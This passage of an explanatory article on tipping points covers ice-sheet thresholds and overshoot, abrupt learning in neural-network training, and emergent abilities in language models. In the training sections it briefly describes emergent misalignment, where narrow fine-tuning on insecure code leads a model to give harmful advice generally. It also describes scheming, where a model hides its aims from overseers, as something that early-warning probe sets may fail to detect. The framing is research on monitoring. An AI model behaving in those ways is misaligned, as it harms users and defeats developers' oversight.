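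The rock underneath has the opposite effect. It rises as the ice gets lighter, which lifts the surface back towards colder air, but this takes centuries to millennia. In one of Bochow and colleagues' simulations, with Greenland's summers 2°C warmer than in the late twentieth century, the ice sheet shrank to 60% of its original volume and then regrew to about 75% as the bedrock rose.

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock below sea level, and in many places the rock slopes down towards the interior. Near the coast, the ice lifts off its bed at the grounding line and continues as a floating shelf, which pushes back against the glacier behind it. If warmer seawater thins the shelf, the glacier flows faster and thins, and some of the ice near the grounding line begins to float, so the line moves inland. The bed is deeper there and the ice is thicker, and thicker ice flows across a grounding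 line faster. The glacier then loses more ice, which thins it again and moves the line further inland. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. If the bed rose inland instead, the same retreat would bring the line to thinner ice, and the loss would slow.

### Estimated thresholds

Most current estimates go back to a 2022 assessment by Armstrong McKay and colleagues, which Lenton and colleagues partly updated in 2023. Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026), in *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, combine the two. The temperatures are global averages above the pre-industrial level, with ranges in brackets:

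| Ice | Threshold (°C) | Time to collapse (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctica | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 (500–13,000) |
| Marine basins of East Antarctica | 3.0 (2.0–6.0) | 2,000 (500–10,000) |

Most newer modelling estimates fall within the ranges in the table. Bochow and colleagues, using two models, found thresholds for Greenland of 1.7°C and 2.3°C. *Multistability and Transient Response of the Greenland Ice Sheet* (Höning, Willeit and colleagues, 2023) reports two thresholds, at 0.6°C and 1.6°C, the first of which is below the table's range. For Antarctica, *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming* (Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 1–2°C of warming would be enough to start the long-term collapse of about 40% of West Antarctica's marine ice.

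The world will probably pass 1.5°C of warming in the late 2020s or the 2030s. According to the 2026 review by Ritchie and colleagues, warming may already have passed the thresholds of both ice sheets.

### The delay before visible loss

A system just past a fold is slow to leave its old state, like the snapping strips described earlier. In the fold equation, the transition takes π/√m time units, which is about 31 if the control parameter m stays at 0.01 and about 314 if it stays at 0.0001.

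In Bochow and colleagues' simulations, Greenland's ice took up to 5,000 years to disappear even with global warming held at about 6.4°C. Close to the tipping threshold, the ice sheet was still changing after 100,000 years in some runs. When temperatures peaked in 2100 and returned to late twentieth-century levels in less than 500 years, the ice sheet lost at most enough ice to raise sea level by about 50 centimetres, or around 7% of its volume, although temperatures had been well past the threshold in the meantime.

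Andernach, Kapsch and Mikolajewicz (2026) found a much longer delay in *Stabilizing feedbacks allow for multiple states of the Greenland Ice Sheet*. They removed all of Greenland's ice in a climate model, which raised the sea level by more than 7 metres. Antarctica did not begin to lose ice until 12,500 years later, but West Antarctica's ice eventually shrank to about 20% of its original volume, probably because of the higher sea level.

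A partial collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already be unavoidable at today's temperatures, according to several models that Ritchie and colleagues cite in their 2026 review. It might not begin for centuries or millennia. Antarctica is already losing ice, but that alone does not show whether the ice sheet has crossed a threshold, because it would also shrink while adjusting to a warmer but stable state. Ritchie and colleagues note that no empirical technique can show that a threshold has been crossed before the transition itself occurs.

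### Overshooting a threshold

If the control parameter goes back below its threshold soon enough, a slow system can recover. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how soon. Their result is easy to check in the fold equation without noise. Let m rise past zero to a peak R and fall again, following m = R − ct², with time t measured from the peak. The equation becomes

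dx/dt = −x² − R + ct²

When c = R², the straight line x = −Rt solves this exactly. The system starts out near the stable state and, long after the peak, ends up near the unstable one. This path is the borderline between recovering and tipping. Along it, m stays above zero for a time T = 2/√R, so the system recovers if

R·T² < 4

The system can stay past the threshold for up to 20 time units if R peaks at 0.01, but only up to 10 if it peaks at 0.04, so quadrupling the overshoot halves the time available.

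Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, apply the rule to warming that peaks and then settles at 1.5°C. The element recovers if

(peak − threshold) / (threshold − 1.5°C) < 16 (τ/T)²

where τ is its recovery time at 1.5°C and T is the time spent above the threshold. Take a threshold of 2°C and a peak of 2.5°C. The left side is then 1, so T must be less than 4τ. An element that recovers in a century has almost 400 years, while one that recovers in five years has less than 20. An observer could in principle estimate τ from the lag-1 autocorrelation, but would still have to know where the threshold is.

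Ritchie and colleagues also tested the idea in a simple model of a polar ice cap with a threshold of 2°C. The ice cap disappeared when warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to return to 1.5°C, but it survived a peak of 5°C when the return took only 120 years. The researchers chose the threshold, and the model represents the ice only by the latitude of its edge, so these durations are not forecasts for Greenland.

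Because the rule squares the duration, shortening an overshoot helps more than lowering its peak by the same proportion. Norman Steinert, a coauthor of the 2026 review, makes a similar point in a statement from CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo. But the review's worked example is inconsistent with the rule. In the example, a 100-year overshoot that peaks 0.1°C above the threshold carries the same risk as a 25-year overshoot that peaks 0.2°C above it. Under the rule, doubling the peak while keeping the risk the same divides the duration by √2, so the second overshoot should last about 71 years.

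The rule is also an approximation that holds only for small overshoots. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) shows that the time available shrinks faster for larger ones, until doubling the peak nearly halves it.

### Greenland after an overshoot

Bochow and colleagues tested overshoots in two detailed models of Greenland. They warmed the region for a century, cooled it over 100 to 10,000 years, and then held the temperature constant. Each simulation covered 100,000 years in total. If global warming was back to 1.5°C by 2200, the ice sheet survived in both models regardless of the peak in 2100, and its long-term contribution to sea level stayed below 1 metre.

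Slower cooling did far more damage. When temperatures returned to late-twentieth-century levels over 1,000 years, the sea rose by up to 1.25 metres before the ice recovered. When the return took 10,000 years, all the ice could melt and raise the sea by 7 metres before growing back. Such an overshoot would not be safe for people living on coasts during those millennia, even though the ice sheet eventually recovered.

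In one of the models, ice lost during a long overshoot did not grow back if the final temperature was less than about 0.5°C below the threshold. Because of this hysteresis, returning to just below the threshold may not restore the ice.

The fastest cooling in these simulations is also unrealistic. The 2026 review estimates that warming could peak at about 1.8°C at most and still feasibly return to 1.5°C by 2100, given the limits on removing carbon dioxide from the air. It recommends returning to around 1°C in the longer term, because the ice sheets' thresholds may be below 1.5°C. Steven Lade, a researcher not involved in the 2021 study, worried in Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that people could misread the study as permission to wait a century or more.

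Much less is known about overshoots in Antarctica, where only a few modelling studies exist. Fast warming may be more dangerous there than the rule implies. *The impact of Earth structure on Antarctic ice sheet tipping thresholds* (Wullenweber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that rapid warming can set off abrupt ice loss at lower temperatures than slow warming does, especially where the Earth beneath is stiffer. Rising bedrock helps hold the ice by making the water at the grounding line shallower, but it may not rise fast enough.

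### Partial collapse

An ice sheet may also have more than two stable states. Andernach and colleagues ran their climate model ten times with carbon dioxide at its pre-industrial level, starting with different amounts of ice on Greenland. The ice settled into one of four states:

| Starting volume (% of pre-industrial) | Final volume (%) | Lasting sea-level rise (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 83 or more | 100 | 0 |
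| 50 to 70 | 50 | 3.7 |
| 33 to 43 | 30 | 5.2 |
| 21 or less | 20 | 5.9 |

The gap between 50% and 100% comes from the shape of the land. Northwestern Greenland is too low and flat to anchor the ice, so ice survives there only if it joins the ice further north.

The run that started at 43% stayed near the 50% state for about 80,000 years. Then the Atlantic circulation strengthened slightly through natural variability, warmer air reached Greenland, and the ice sheet dropped to the 30% state. This resembles noise-induced tipping and suggests that a state can look permanent for a very long time yet be only weakly stable.

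These results suggest that the ice sheet would collapse in several steps rather than all at once, although even the smallest step down from its present state would raise sea level by 3.7 metres. They also suggest a point of no return that people could measure directly. Once Greenland has lost somewhere between 17% and 30% of its ice, returning to the pre-industrial climate would not bring all of it back. This threshold is roughly where the unstable state lies in the fold equation. If the climate stayed warmer, the unstable state would probably be closer to today's ice volume, so the ice sheet could lose less ice before reaching it. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet* (2026) reports that the team has not yet determined the temperatures at which the transitions would occur.

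The number of states depends on the model. One of Bochow and colleagues' models had several intermediate states, with between 50% and 90% of the present ice, while the other had none, although both calculate bedrock movement in the same way. Lohmann accepts that intermediate states are plausible for Greenland, because the south is warmer but gets far more snow, and simulations have left ice in either the north or the south. But some of these states could be artefacts of coarse models and might merge in finer ones.

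Antarctica is larger and more varied than Greenland. According to Winkelmann and colleagues, some of its drainage basins would lose ice gradually as the climate warms, while others have their own thresholds. Marine parts of East Antarctica could become unstable at 2–5°C of warming and add about 5 metres to sea level. They conclude that Antarctica is several interacting tipping systems rather than a single tipping element.

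### Prospects for a warning

Ice sheets meet the first two of the five conditions for a usable warning better than the Atlantic circulation does. Ice volume is a natural measure of an ice sheet's state, and satellites can track it. Model results are also fairly consistent in showing that feedback is strong enough to create other stable states, though the number of states varies between models.

Ice sheets are far from meeting the condition of slow drift, because greenhouse gases are warming the planet over decades and an ice sheet takes millennia to adjust. Its fluctuations are therefore poor evidence of the state it is heading for. Satellite records cover a few decades, a tiny part of the recovery time that would have to be measured from them. Ice cores go back much further, and Bochow and colleagues mention a study that found precursor signals in cores from central-western Greenland, but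 such records have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

Past collapses help somewhat in locating thresholds. Ice retreated substantially in East Antarctica's Wilkes Basin during past warm periods 1–2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. This is evidence that modest warming can cause such retreat, but it doesn't show whether rising variance or autocorrelation would have given warning.

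### The dispute over the word "tipping"

Some critics think the term "tipping point" is misleading. The Breakthrough Institute's *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* (2023) objects that "tipping" suggests sudden change, yet changes that take 20 years or less are the exception in the climate, and ice sheets take centuries to change. The word "point" also suggests a single, known threshold, which scientists rarely have. The essay argues that this image of a cliff encourages fatalism and makes slow but useful work, such as developing new low-carbon technology, look pointless.

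Some climate scientists share the concern about precision. In Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points*, Gerrit Lohmann of the Alfred Wegener Institute (not the Lohmann cited above) prefers to speak of "critical ranges", because natural fluctuations can make a system tip earlier or later. Estimates of Greenland's tipping point run from 0.8°C to 3.0°C of warming, which supports his preference.

The objection about speed is weaker. Many researchers place the tipping point where a change begins to sustain itself, which may be long before its full extent is visible. Johannes Lohmann's definition requires two stable states under the same conditions but sets no limit on how long the transition between them takes. On this view, a slow collapse counts as tipping once it can no longer be stopped, although the people who cause it may never see most of it. Even the Breakthrough Institute's essay accepts that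 warming could push Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier past a threshold into irreversible loss over centuries.

Overshooting a critical temperature commits an ice sheet to collapse only if temperatures stay too high for too long. Collapse becomes unavoidable once the sheet has lost so much ice that it would not grow back in whatever climate follows. In Greenland, cooling could still prevent collapse even centuries after the threshold is crossed. Warm-water coral reefs can collapse within about ten years, which leaves almost no time for cooling to save them.

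## Sudden learning during the training of neural networks

Researchers can train a small neural network as often as they like to test whether a warning signal works, which they can't do with the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Some networks learn abruptly after a long period without visible progress. Such a change is a phase transition in training, a rapid reorganisation of the network that often brings a new ability.

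### Training and loss

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 and 4.6 nats when p is 0.01.

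At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the move. The program normally estimates the loss from a small random batch of examples, which makes each step noisy, and smaller batches add more noise. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review of about 200 papers, Farid (2026) compares this to a marble sliding down a landscape in which height is the loss. A valley is then a stable state, and the randomness of the batches is like weather in the climate.

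### Grokking

Grokking happens when a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in networks learning modular arithmetic. One common exercise is to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Ping Wang (2026) trained networks on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums and tested them on the rest. A network soon gets every training sum right while still failing on the test sums. After a long delay, its accuracy on the test sums rises quickly to almost 100%.

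The delay depends on the training settings. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) used a similar task and counted a network as having grokked once its test accuracy passed 99%. This took 3,398 steps on average at one level of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero throughout training, and about 1,528 steps at twice that level.

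Test accuracy gives little warning before it jumps, but the weights may be changing all along. Farid cites work in which measures of the internal circuit for arithmetic improved steadily before the jump. A sudden change in accuracy can therefore be the last stage of a gradual change inside the network.

### Induction heads

Attention heads in language models let the prediction of the next token draw on earlier parts of the text. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current token and makes whatever followed them more likely. If an article has already mentioned Marta Kowalczyk, an induction head helps the model predict "Kowalczyk" when "Marta" appears again. This requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which links each token to the one before it.

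Induction heads form during a short period of training that leaves a visible bump in the loss curve. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied this process in Pythia, a family of public language models whose developers saved copies at many points in training. Howe measured how much better the models predicted a random sequence the second time it appeared. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training, the advantage was 0.02 nats. At the next saved copy it was 9.7 nats, meaning the models gave the correct token a probability roughly 16,000 times higher on the second appearance than on the first. The previous-token head was already well developed before the jump.

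### A slow departure from memorisation

Whether grokking can be predicted depends on what causes the delay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) attribute it to critical slowing down. They studied a simple classifier that adds a constant, the bias, to a weighted sum of each example's d features. In the version they analyse mathematically, all N training examples have the same label and the features are pure noise. The classifier should learn to ignore the features and rely on the bias, but it can also lower its training loss by using chance patterns in the noise.

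When N and d are large, the outcome depends on the ratio d/N. If the ratio is above 1/2, some accidental pattern almost certainly fits every training example, and the classifier keeps relying on it indefinitely. If the ratio is below 1/2, no such pattern fits them all, and the classifier eventually gets every new example right. Just below 1/2, one pattern nearly fits. Relying on it is an unstable solution, but so weakly unstable that training can stay close to it for a very long time.

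Beck and colleagues also solve a version with two training points, in which the weight on the noise settles at

ln(1/(1 − 2λ)) / (2(1 − λ)), with λ = d/N.

For noise of size 1, this is 1.3 at λ = 0.4, 3.8 at λ = 0.49 and 6.2 at λ = 0.499. The bias must outweigh this value before the classifier does well on new examples. But the bias grows only as the logarithm of training time, so each extra unit of bias multiplies the training time needed by about 2.7.

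This slowing differs from the kind that climate scientists look for. The control parameter, d/N, stays fixed during a run, so the network is not drifting towards a threshold and there is no reason to expect its recovery rate to fall as the jump approaches. The delay is more like the one in the plastic strips that had just passed their fold. Even so, the jump is predictable in principle, because accuracy on new examples in this model depends only on the ratio of the bias to the noise weights, and an observer could watch that ratio grow.

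Beck and colleagues proved their result only for this linear classifier. They point to a similar slowdown in linear regression, at d/N = 1, and conjecture that grokking in other networks also happens near a critical point.

### A chance escape

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the network is trapped in a stable state until the noise of training happens to push it out. Their example is a three-layer linear network with 170 weights, trained on two patterns with a penalty on large weights. Over a range of penalties, the network had two stable states, one in which it had learned both patterns and one in which it had learned only the stronger. If the penalty becomes too large, the state with both patterns learned disappears through a fold, and the change shows hysteresis.

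A network with random starting weights learned both patterns in about 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. Ersoy and Wiesner then started a network in the poorer state, where it stayed for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the second pattern. Another network, which started with neither pattern, needed more than 10,000 epochs and improved in two jumps.

The theory predicts the average wait τ from the batch size B and the learning rate η:

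ln τ = ln τ₀ + c·B/η

τ₀ and c are constants. The equation is Kramers' formula again, with the noise coming from small batches and a high learning rate. The wait is extremely sensitive to both settings. If it is 100 times τ₀, doubling the batch size makes it 10,000 times τ₀. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate tenfold but did not vary the batch size. The logarithm of the waiting time fell very close to the predicted straight line (R² = 0.991). The barrier they inferred from the slope was about 50 times the one they calculated along the easiest way out. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

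If this account is right, variance and autocorrelation should stay level before the jump, as in other noise-induced tipping under constant conditions. A developer could still estimate the probability of escape per epoch and change it by adjusting the batch size or learning rate.

However, Ersoy and Wiesner have not shown how an ordinary training run would end up in the trap. They put their networks there deliberately, and the network that started normally was not delayed. In a later experiment, they trained a network on only 25 examples and reproduced the familiar gap between training and test performance, but that network also began in the trap.

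Repeated runs can help decide between the accounts. Waiting times for a single chance escape are roughly exponentially distributed, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with modular addition, the time to grokking was 3,398 ± 361 steps, a spread of only about 11%. That is too regular for a single rare event, unless most of the time passes before the network enters the trap. The timing of induction heads is also regular. In 30 of Howe's training runs that differed only in their random numbers, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If the waiting times had been exponentially distributed, the longest would typically have been around a hundred times the shortest.

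This evidence favours a slow, mostly predictable process in these two tasks. It doesn't rule out chance escape elsewhere, and Ersoy and Wiesner suspect that the word "grokking" covers several mechanisms.

### Hennick and Corlouer's signal

Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, devised a warning signal that applies critical slowing down to training. It starts with a probe set, a fixed collection of examples. At regular intervals during training, the analyst records the network's loss on each example separately. From the most recent measurements, in a sliding window, the analyst then calculates the covariance of every pair of examples i and j:

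Cᵢⱼ = average of (ℓᵢ − mean of ℓᵢ)(ℓⱼ − mean of ℓⱼ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and the averages are taken over the window. The covariance is large when two losses rise and fall together. Hennick and Corlouer call the resulting table the "2-datapoint reduced density matrix", after a tool from quantum chemistry.

Hennick and Corlouer then compute the matrix's eigenvalues, each of which gives the strength of one independent pattern of joint movement. The warning signal is the variance of the eigenvalues, which they call the spectral heat capacity. A second measure, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns are active. It is usually defined as the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares.

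Suppose two losses each fluctuate with a variance of 1. If they fluctuate independently, both eigenvalues are 1, so the variance of the eigenvalues is 0 and the participation ratio is 2. If the losses have a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The variance of the eigenvalues rises to 0.81 and the participation ratio falls to 1.1, although each loss still has a variance of 1.

A new ability should give an early signal because it usually helps with many examples at once. Before it is good enough to lower the average loss, random training steps may already be moving the weights back and forth in the direction the ability will use, which makes the losses on all the relevant examples move together. The method takes little compute because it needs only the losses and their covariances. For the first few steps of training, when there is no history to use, the analyst can apply small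 random changes to the weights instead.

The order in which the two measures change may also be informative. If the eigenvalue variance peaks first, the network is probably passing through a bottleneck in which one direction dominates. If the participation ratio rises first, several directions are losing stability together before one dominates.

Hennick and Corlouer prove that the signal gives early warning of second-order phase transitions, in which the old state gradually loses stability and the new one grows out of it continuously. Their proof does not cover first-order transitions, in which both states are stable at the same time and the system jumps from one to the other. Only first-order transitions have the alternative stable states and hysteresis that the strict definition of a tipping point requires. A first-order jump might still show slowing if the old state lasted until its fold,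 but not if noise ended it sooner, as in Ersoy and Wiesner's trap.

### Tests on four transitions

Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal on deep linear networks, induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment, and found that it gave early warning in all four with almost no tuning. Deep linear networks are the easiest to interpret because they learn one pattern after another, with plateaus in between. Their losses began to move together as the weights turned towards a new pattern, before that pattern had grown strong.

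Emergent misalignment is the test most clearly relevant to safety. It occurs when developers train a finished language model further on one narrow kind of bad example and the model begins to behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. A developer who checked only the code could miss the change, so a signal during the extra training would be valuable.

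These results are hard to evaluate because, according to Howe, the paper gives no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler methods. Without lead times, it is unclear how many training steps of warning a developer would get. Hennick and Corlouer also chose transitions they already knew how to produce and locate, then looked at where the signal peaked. This kind of test risks the prosecutor's fallacy, because it does not show how often the same peak appears when no transition follows.

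### Gradual learning

The signal might also respond to gradual learning, because it detects any losses that move together. Suppose the losses on 100 probe examples all fall steadily at the same rate. Over any window, their covariance matrix has one large eigenvalue and 99 that are zero, which is the pattern that is supposed to indicate a transition. An analyst could remove the steady trend first, but real learning is rarely even enough for this to remove all the shared movement.

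The eigenvalue variance also depends on how much the losses fluctuate. If every loss fluctuates twice as much, the eigenvalues quadruple and their variance rises sixteenfold, even though the losses are no better coordinated. Raising the learning rate could have this effect. The participation ratio would not change, which is a good reason to report both.

### Choosing the probe set

A more serious limitation is that the probe set must contain examples that depend on the ability in question, or the losses will not show when the model acquires it. Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge this and compare it to a problem in quantum chemistry, where a calculation with the wrong basis functions can miss the breaking of a chemical bond. A small random sample represents the whole task in modular addition, but a general-purpose language model has far too many abilities for such a sample to cover.

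The abilities that developers most want to catch may be the hardest to represent in a probe set. To watch for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it, a developer might include examples about blackmail, pursuing goals and recognising tests, but couldn't be sure that these would detect every form of scheming. Similarly, a probe set made up only of code would leave out the unrelated questions on which emergent misalignment appears.

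The choice of measurement also matters. Wang and colleagues followed 100 training sums and compared several quantities in four runs that grokked. Alarms based on the probability of the correct answer went off in all four runs, but in only two before the jump. Alarms based on the network's internal activity never went off. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their method, which works better on single numbers than on long lists of them, and do not conclude that the internal activity contains no useful information.

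Some researchers have looked for signals that do not require examples of a particular ability. Xu (2026) ranks attention heads by how varied their output is over the course of training. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, this measure rose before the heads specialised. The measure shows that a head is doing something, but Xu still needs a test for a known task to find out what. Howe also built a signal that needed no labelled examples, and at first it seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead. In a confirmation test that Howe had specified in advance, the signal gave false alarms and responded mostly to changes Howe had made to the training procedure.

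### Measured false alarms

Wang and colleagues published the false-alarm rate that Hennick and Corlouer left out. They fitted a simple linear model to the way the answer probabilities changed over short windows, and raised an alarm when the model fitted much worse than usual for that run. They tested it on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not:

| Alarm rule | Grokking detected | False alarms | Median warning (steps) |
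|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Error above 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Error above 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

They had chosen the middle rule in advance. It raised ten alarms, but only four were correct, and the uncertainty range for the median warning was 142 to 2,426 steps. The same rule detected nothing in another group of runs with different random numbers. Climate researchers cannot produce a similar table because they cannot observe twelve Atlantic circulations that never collapse.

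Other studies report longer warnings, but these are less useful than they look. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports about 12,000 steps of warning, roughly half the training budget. It counts from the first step at which the forecast is within 20% of the true grokking time, and nobody can identify that step until the network has grokked. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) found a signal before the jump in 11 of 13 runs, with a lead of 53% to 97% of the time to grokking. But 12 of the 13 runs grokked, so only one could have shown a false alarm.

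Ping Wang's signal comes from simulated cascades, in which a large gradient, the number that determines how a weight changes, spreads to other weights. The signal distinguished networks that would grok from those that wouldn't 100 to 200 epochs in advance. However, calculating it requires several networks of different sizes, so it can't provide a warning during a single training run. In a companion paper, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) repeated a tiny learning task with 1,000 sets of random numbers. The unevenness of the network's weight distribution peaked within 10 epochs of the jump, which helps locate the change but not predict it.

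### A forecast from a known component

Howe ran a stricter test using induction heads. In the 30 runs mentioned above, Howe trained two-layer language models on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe also trained 15 control models that could not form induction heads. Ten were trained on the same language without the repetition, and five had only one layer. The alarm went off when the previous-token head reached a set strength.

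The warning signal became strong enough to set off the alarm a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the steps from the start of the run to that point. The models reached this signal strength in almost the same order as they later gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). None of the controls set off the alarm. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change had already begun.

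Howe then fixed the rule and used it to forecast a 300-step interval in which the ability would appear in each of 20 new models. It appeared within the interval in all 10 models with a wider network, and in 9 of the 10 that learned a different artificial language. This is good evidence that such forecasts work in small models, though there were few controls. A rule that gives no false alarms in ten trials could plausibly still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

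Howe also designed a language to make the rule fail. The previous token was useful by itself in this language, so previous-token heads formed even in models that could never form induction heads, and the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 controls. A stricter rule, which also required some early success at copying, gave no false alarms in these controls and a median warning of 1,900 steps.

This method tracks a part that the later ability needs, much as the freshwater transport at 34°S tracks the feedback behind an Atlantic collapse. It does not rely on critical slowing down. Lohmann's advice to work out the mechanism before deciding what to measure seems to apply equally well to neural networks.

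Howe's experiments also show how an alarm can fail when conditions change. In a set of 466 grokking runs, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning under ordinary training. It lost that lead time when Howe altered the training procedure, because the alterations disturbed the features that kept false alarms down. A simpler alarm still worked in the altered runs but was more prone to false alarms elsewhere.

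### How far the climate conditions apply

Training runs easily meet two of the five conditions for a usable warning. The record can be as long and uniform as the developer chooses, and there are many past transitions. Researchers can also measure stability directly by disturbing the network. Wang and colleagues added small disturbances to the weights and found that the network strayed about three times as far in windows where their alarm signal was high.

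The other conditions are more doubtful. During a plateau, test accuracy is steady but the weights may still be moving, so it's often unclear whether the network is in a stable state. Ersoy and Wiesner's model has a second stable state, but Beck and colleagues' classifier has only one final outcome for each value of d/N. A training run may also have no control parameter drifting slowly towards a threshold, because the settings can stay constant throughout.

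Instability can also be a normal part of training. Farid describes experiments in which the curvature of the loss landscape increased until the network reached the edge of stability, then stayed near it while the loss kept falling. In the direction of highest curvature, each step multiplies a small deviation by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. At the edge, ηh equals 2 and the factor is −1, so the deviation flips sign at every step without shrinking. Near a fold, the factor approaches +1 instead. An analyst looking for autocorrelation near +1 would therefore miss this instability, while one who treated any loss of stability as a warning might see warnings for much of the run.

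### Larger models

There appears to be no published test of these signals on a frontier-scale training run. Xu's largest model has 7 billion weights, about a billion of which are active for any one token. Howe examined saved versions of public models from three families, and in each family the previous-token head formed before the ability to copy. In OLMo-2, for example, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens of training, and the ability was present in the next version Howe examined, saved after 21 billion. Versions saved that far apart confirm the order of events but are much too widely spaced to test a forecast.

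Public models have another weakness as test cases. All five Pythia models that Howe examined gained the ability at about 2.1 billion tokens, probably because they shared the same batch size and length of text. With only one run per configuration, nobody can tell whether an earlier alarm would have meant an earlier ability. A frontier developer has the same problem, since repeating a very large run to test an alarm would be extremely expensive.

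Developers could instead calibrate an alarm on many small runs and use it on a large one. Howe found some support for this. Across 80 small runs with different settings, the ability typically appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off, so after an alarm at step 10,000, developers would expect the ability at about step 11,900. Nobody knows whether that ratio holds for much larger models or for other abilities. Howe's method also requires knowing what forms in a model before the ability appears, and researchers understand this far better for copying a repeated phrase than for deceiving developers.

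## Jumps in ability from one AI model to the next

Most people first see a new AI ability when a company releases a new model, usually trained with more computing power, more data or a better method than the last one. If the new model can reliably do something the previous one couldn't, the developer seems to have crossed a threshold. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how often that description is right.

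### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The paper collects results from several families of language models and plots them against the computation used in training. On many tasks, the models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion weights, and on four- and five-digit numbers until they had 175 billion.

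A model's failure at a task does not show that a similar design will still fail with more computation. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and roughly eight times as much computation.

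Wei and colleagues described these changes as phase transitions and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. They also cautioned that the thresholds were not fixed. A method for teaching models to follow instructions seemed to need 68 billion weights, but another team soon made it work in smaller models of a different design. The similarly titled 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* counts 137 emergent abilities in the appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper.

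### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of these jumps to the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p. A test that accepts only a perfect answer gives an average score of p⁵. As p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the score goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results using continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

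Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models that still scored close to chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because some abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a whole string of symbols right. They also couldn't use the falling loss to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

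Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If a model picks the most probable of four options, a small rise in the probability of the right one can turn a wrong answer into a correct one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the analysis on two large multiple-choice exams with two continuous measures. These were the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities and equals 0.75 for a model that gives each of four options an equal chance. Both measures, like accuracy, began to improve only once the model's general training loss had fallen below a certain level.

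This is good evidence that scoring does not explain every case. Du and colleagues use "tipping point" to mean the level of loss at which improvement begins. A tipping point in the strict sense would also require two stable states at the same loss.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time during the training of a small model, which provides little evidence about differences between finished models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes how the argument has shifted from whether a measure is continuous to what a given score means for mastery of the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

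For anyone hoping for a warning, the two sides differ less than they seem to, because users care whether a model can finish a task, and that can change abruptly even if all the abilities it depends on improve smoothly.

### Fifty steps in a row

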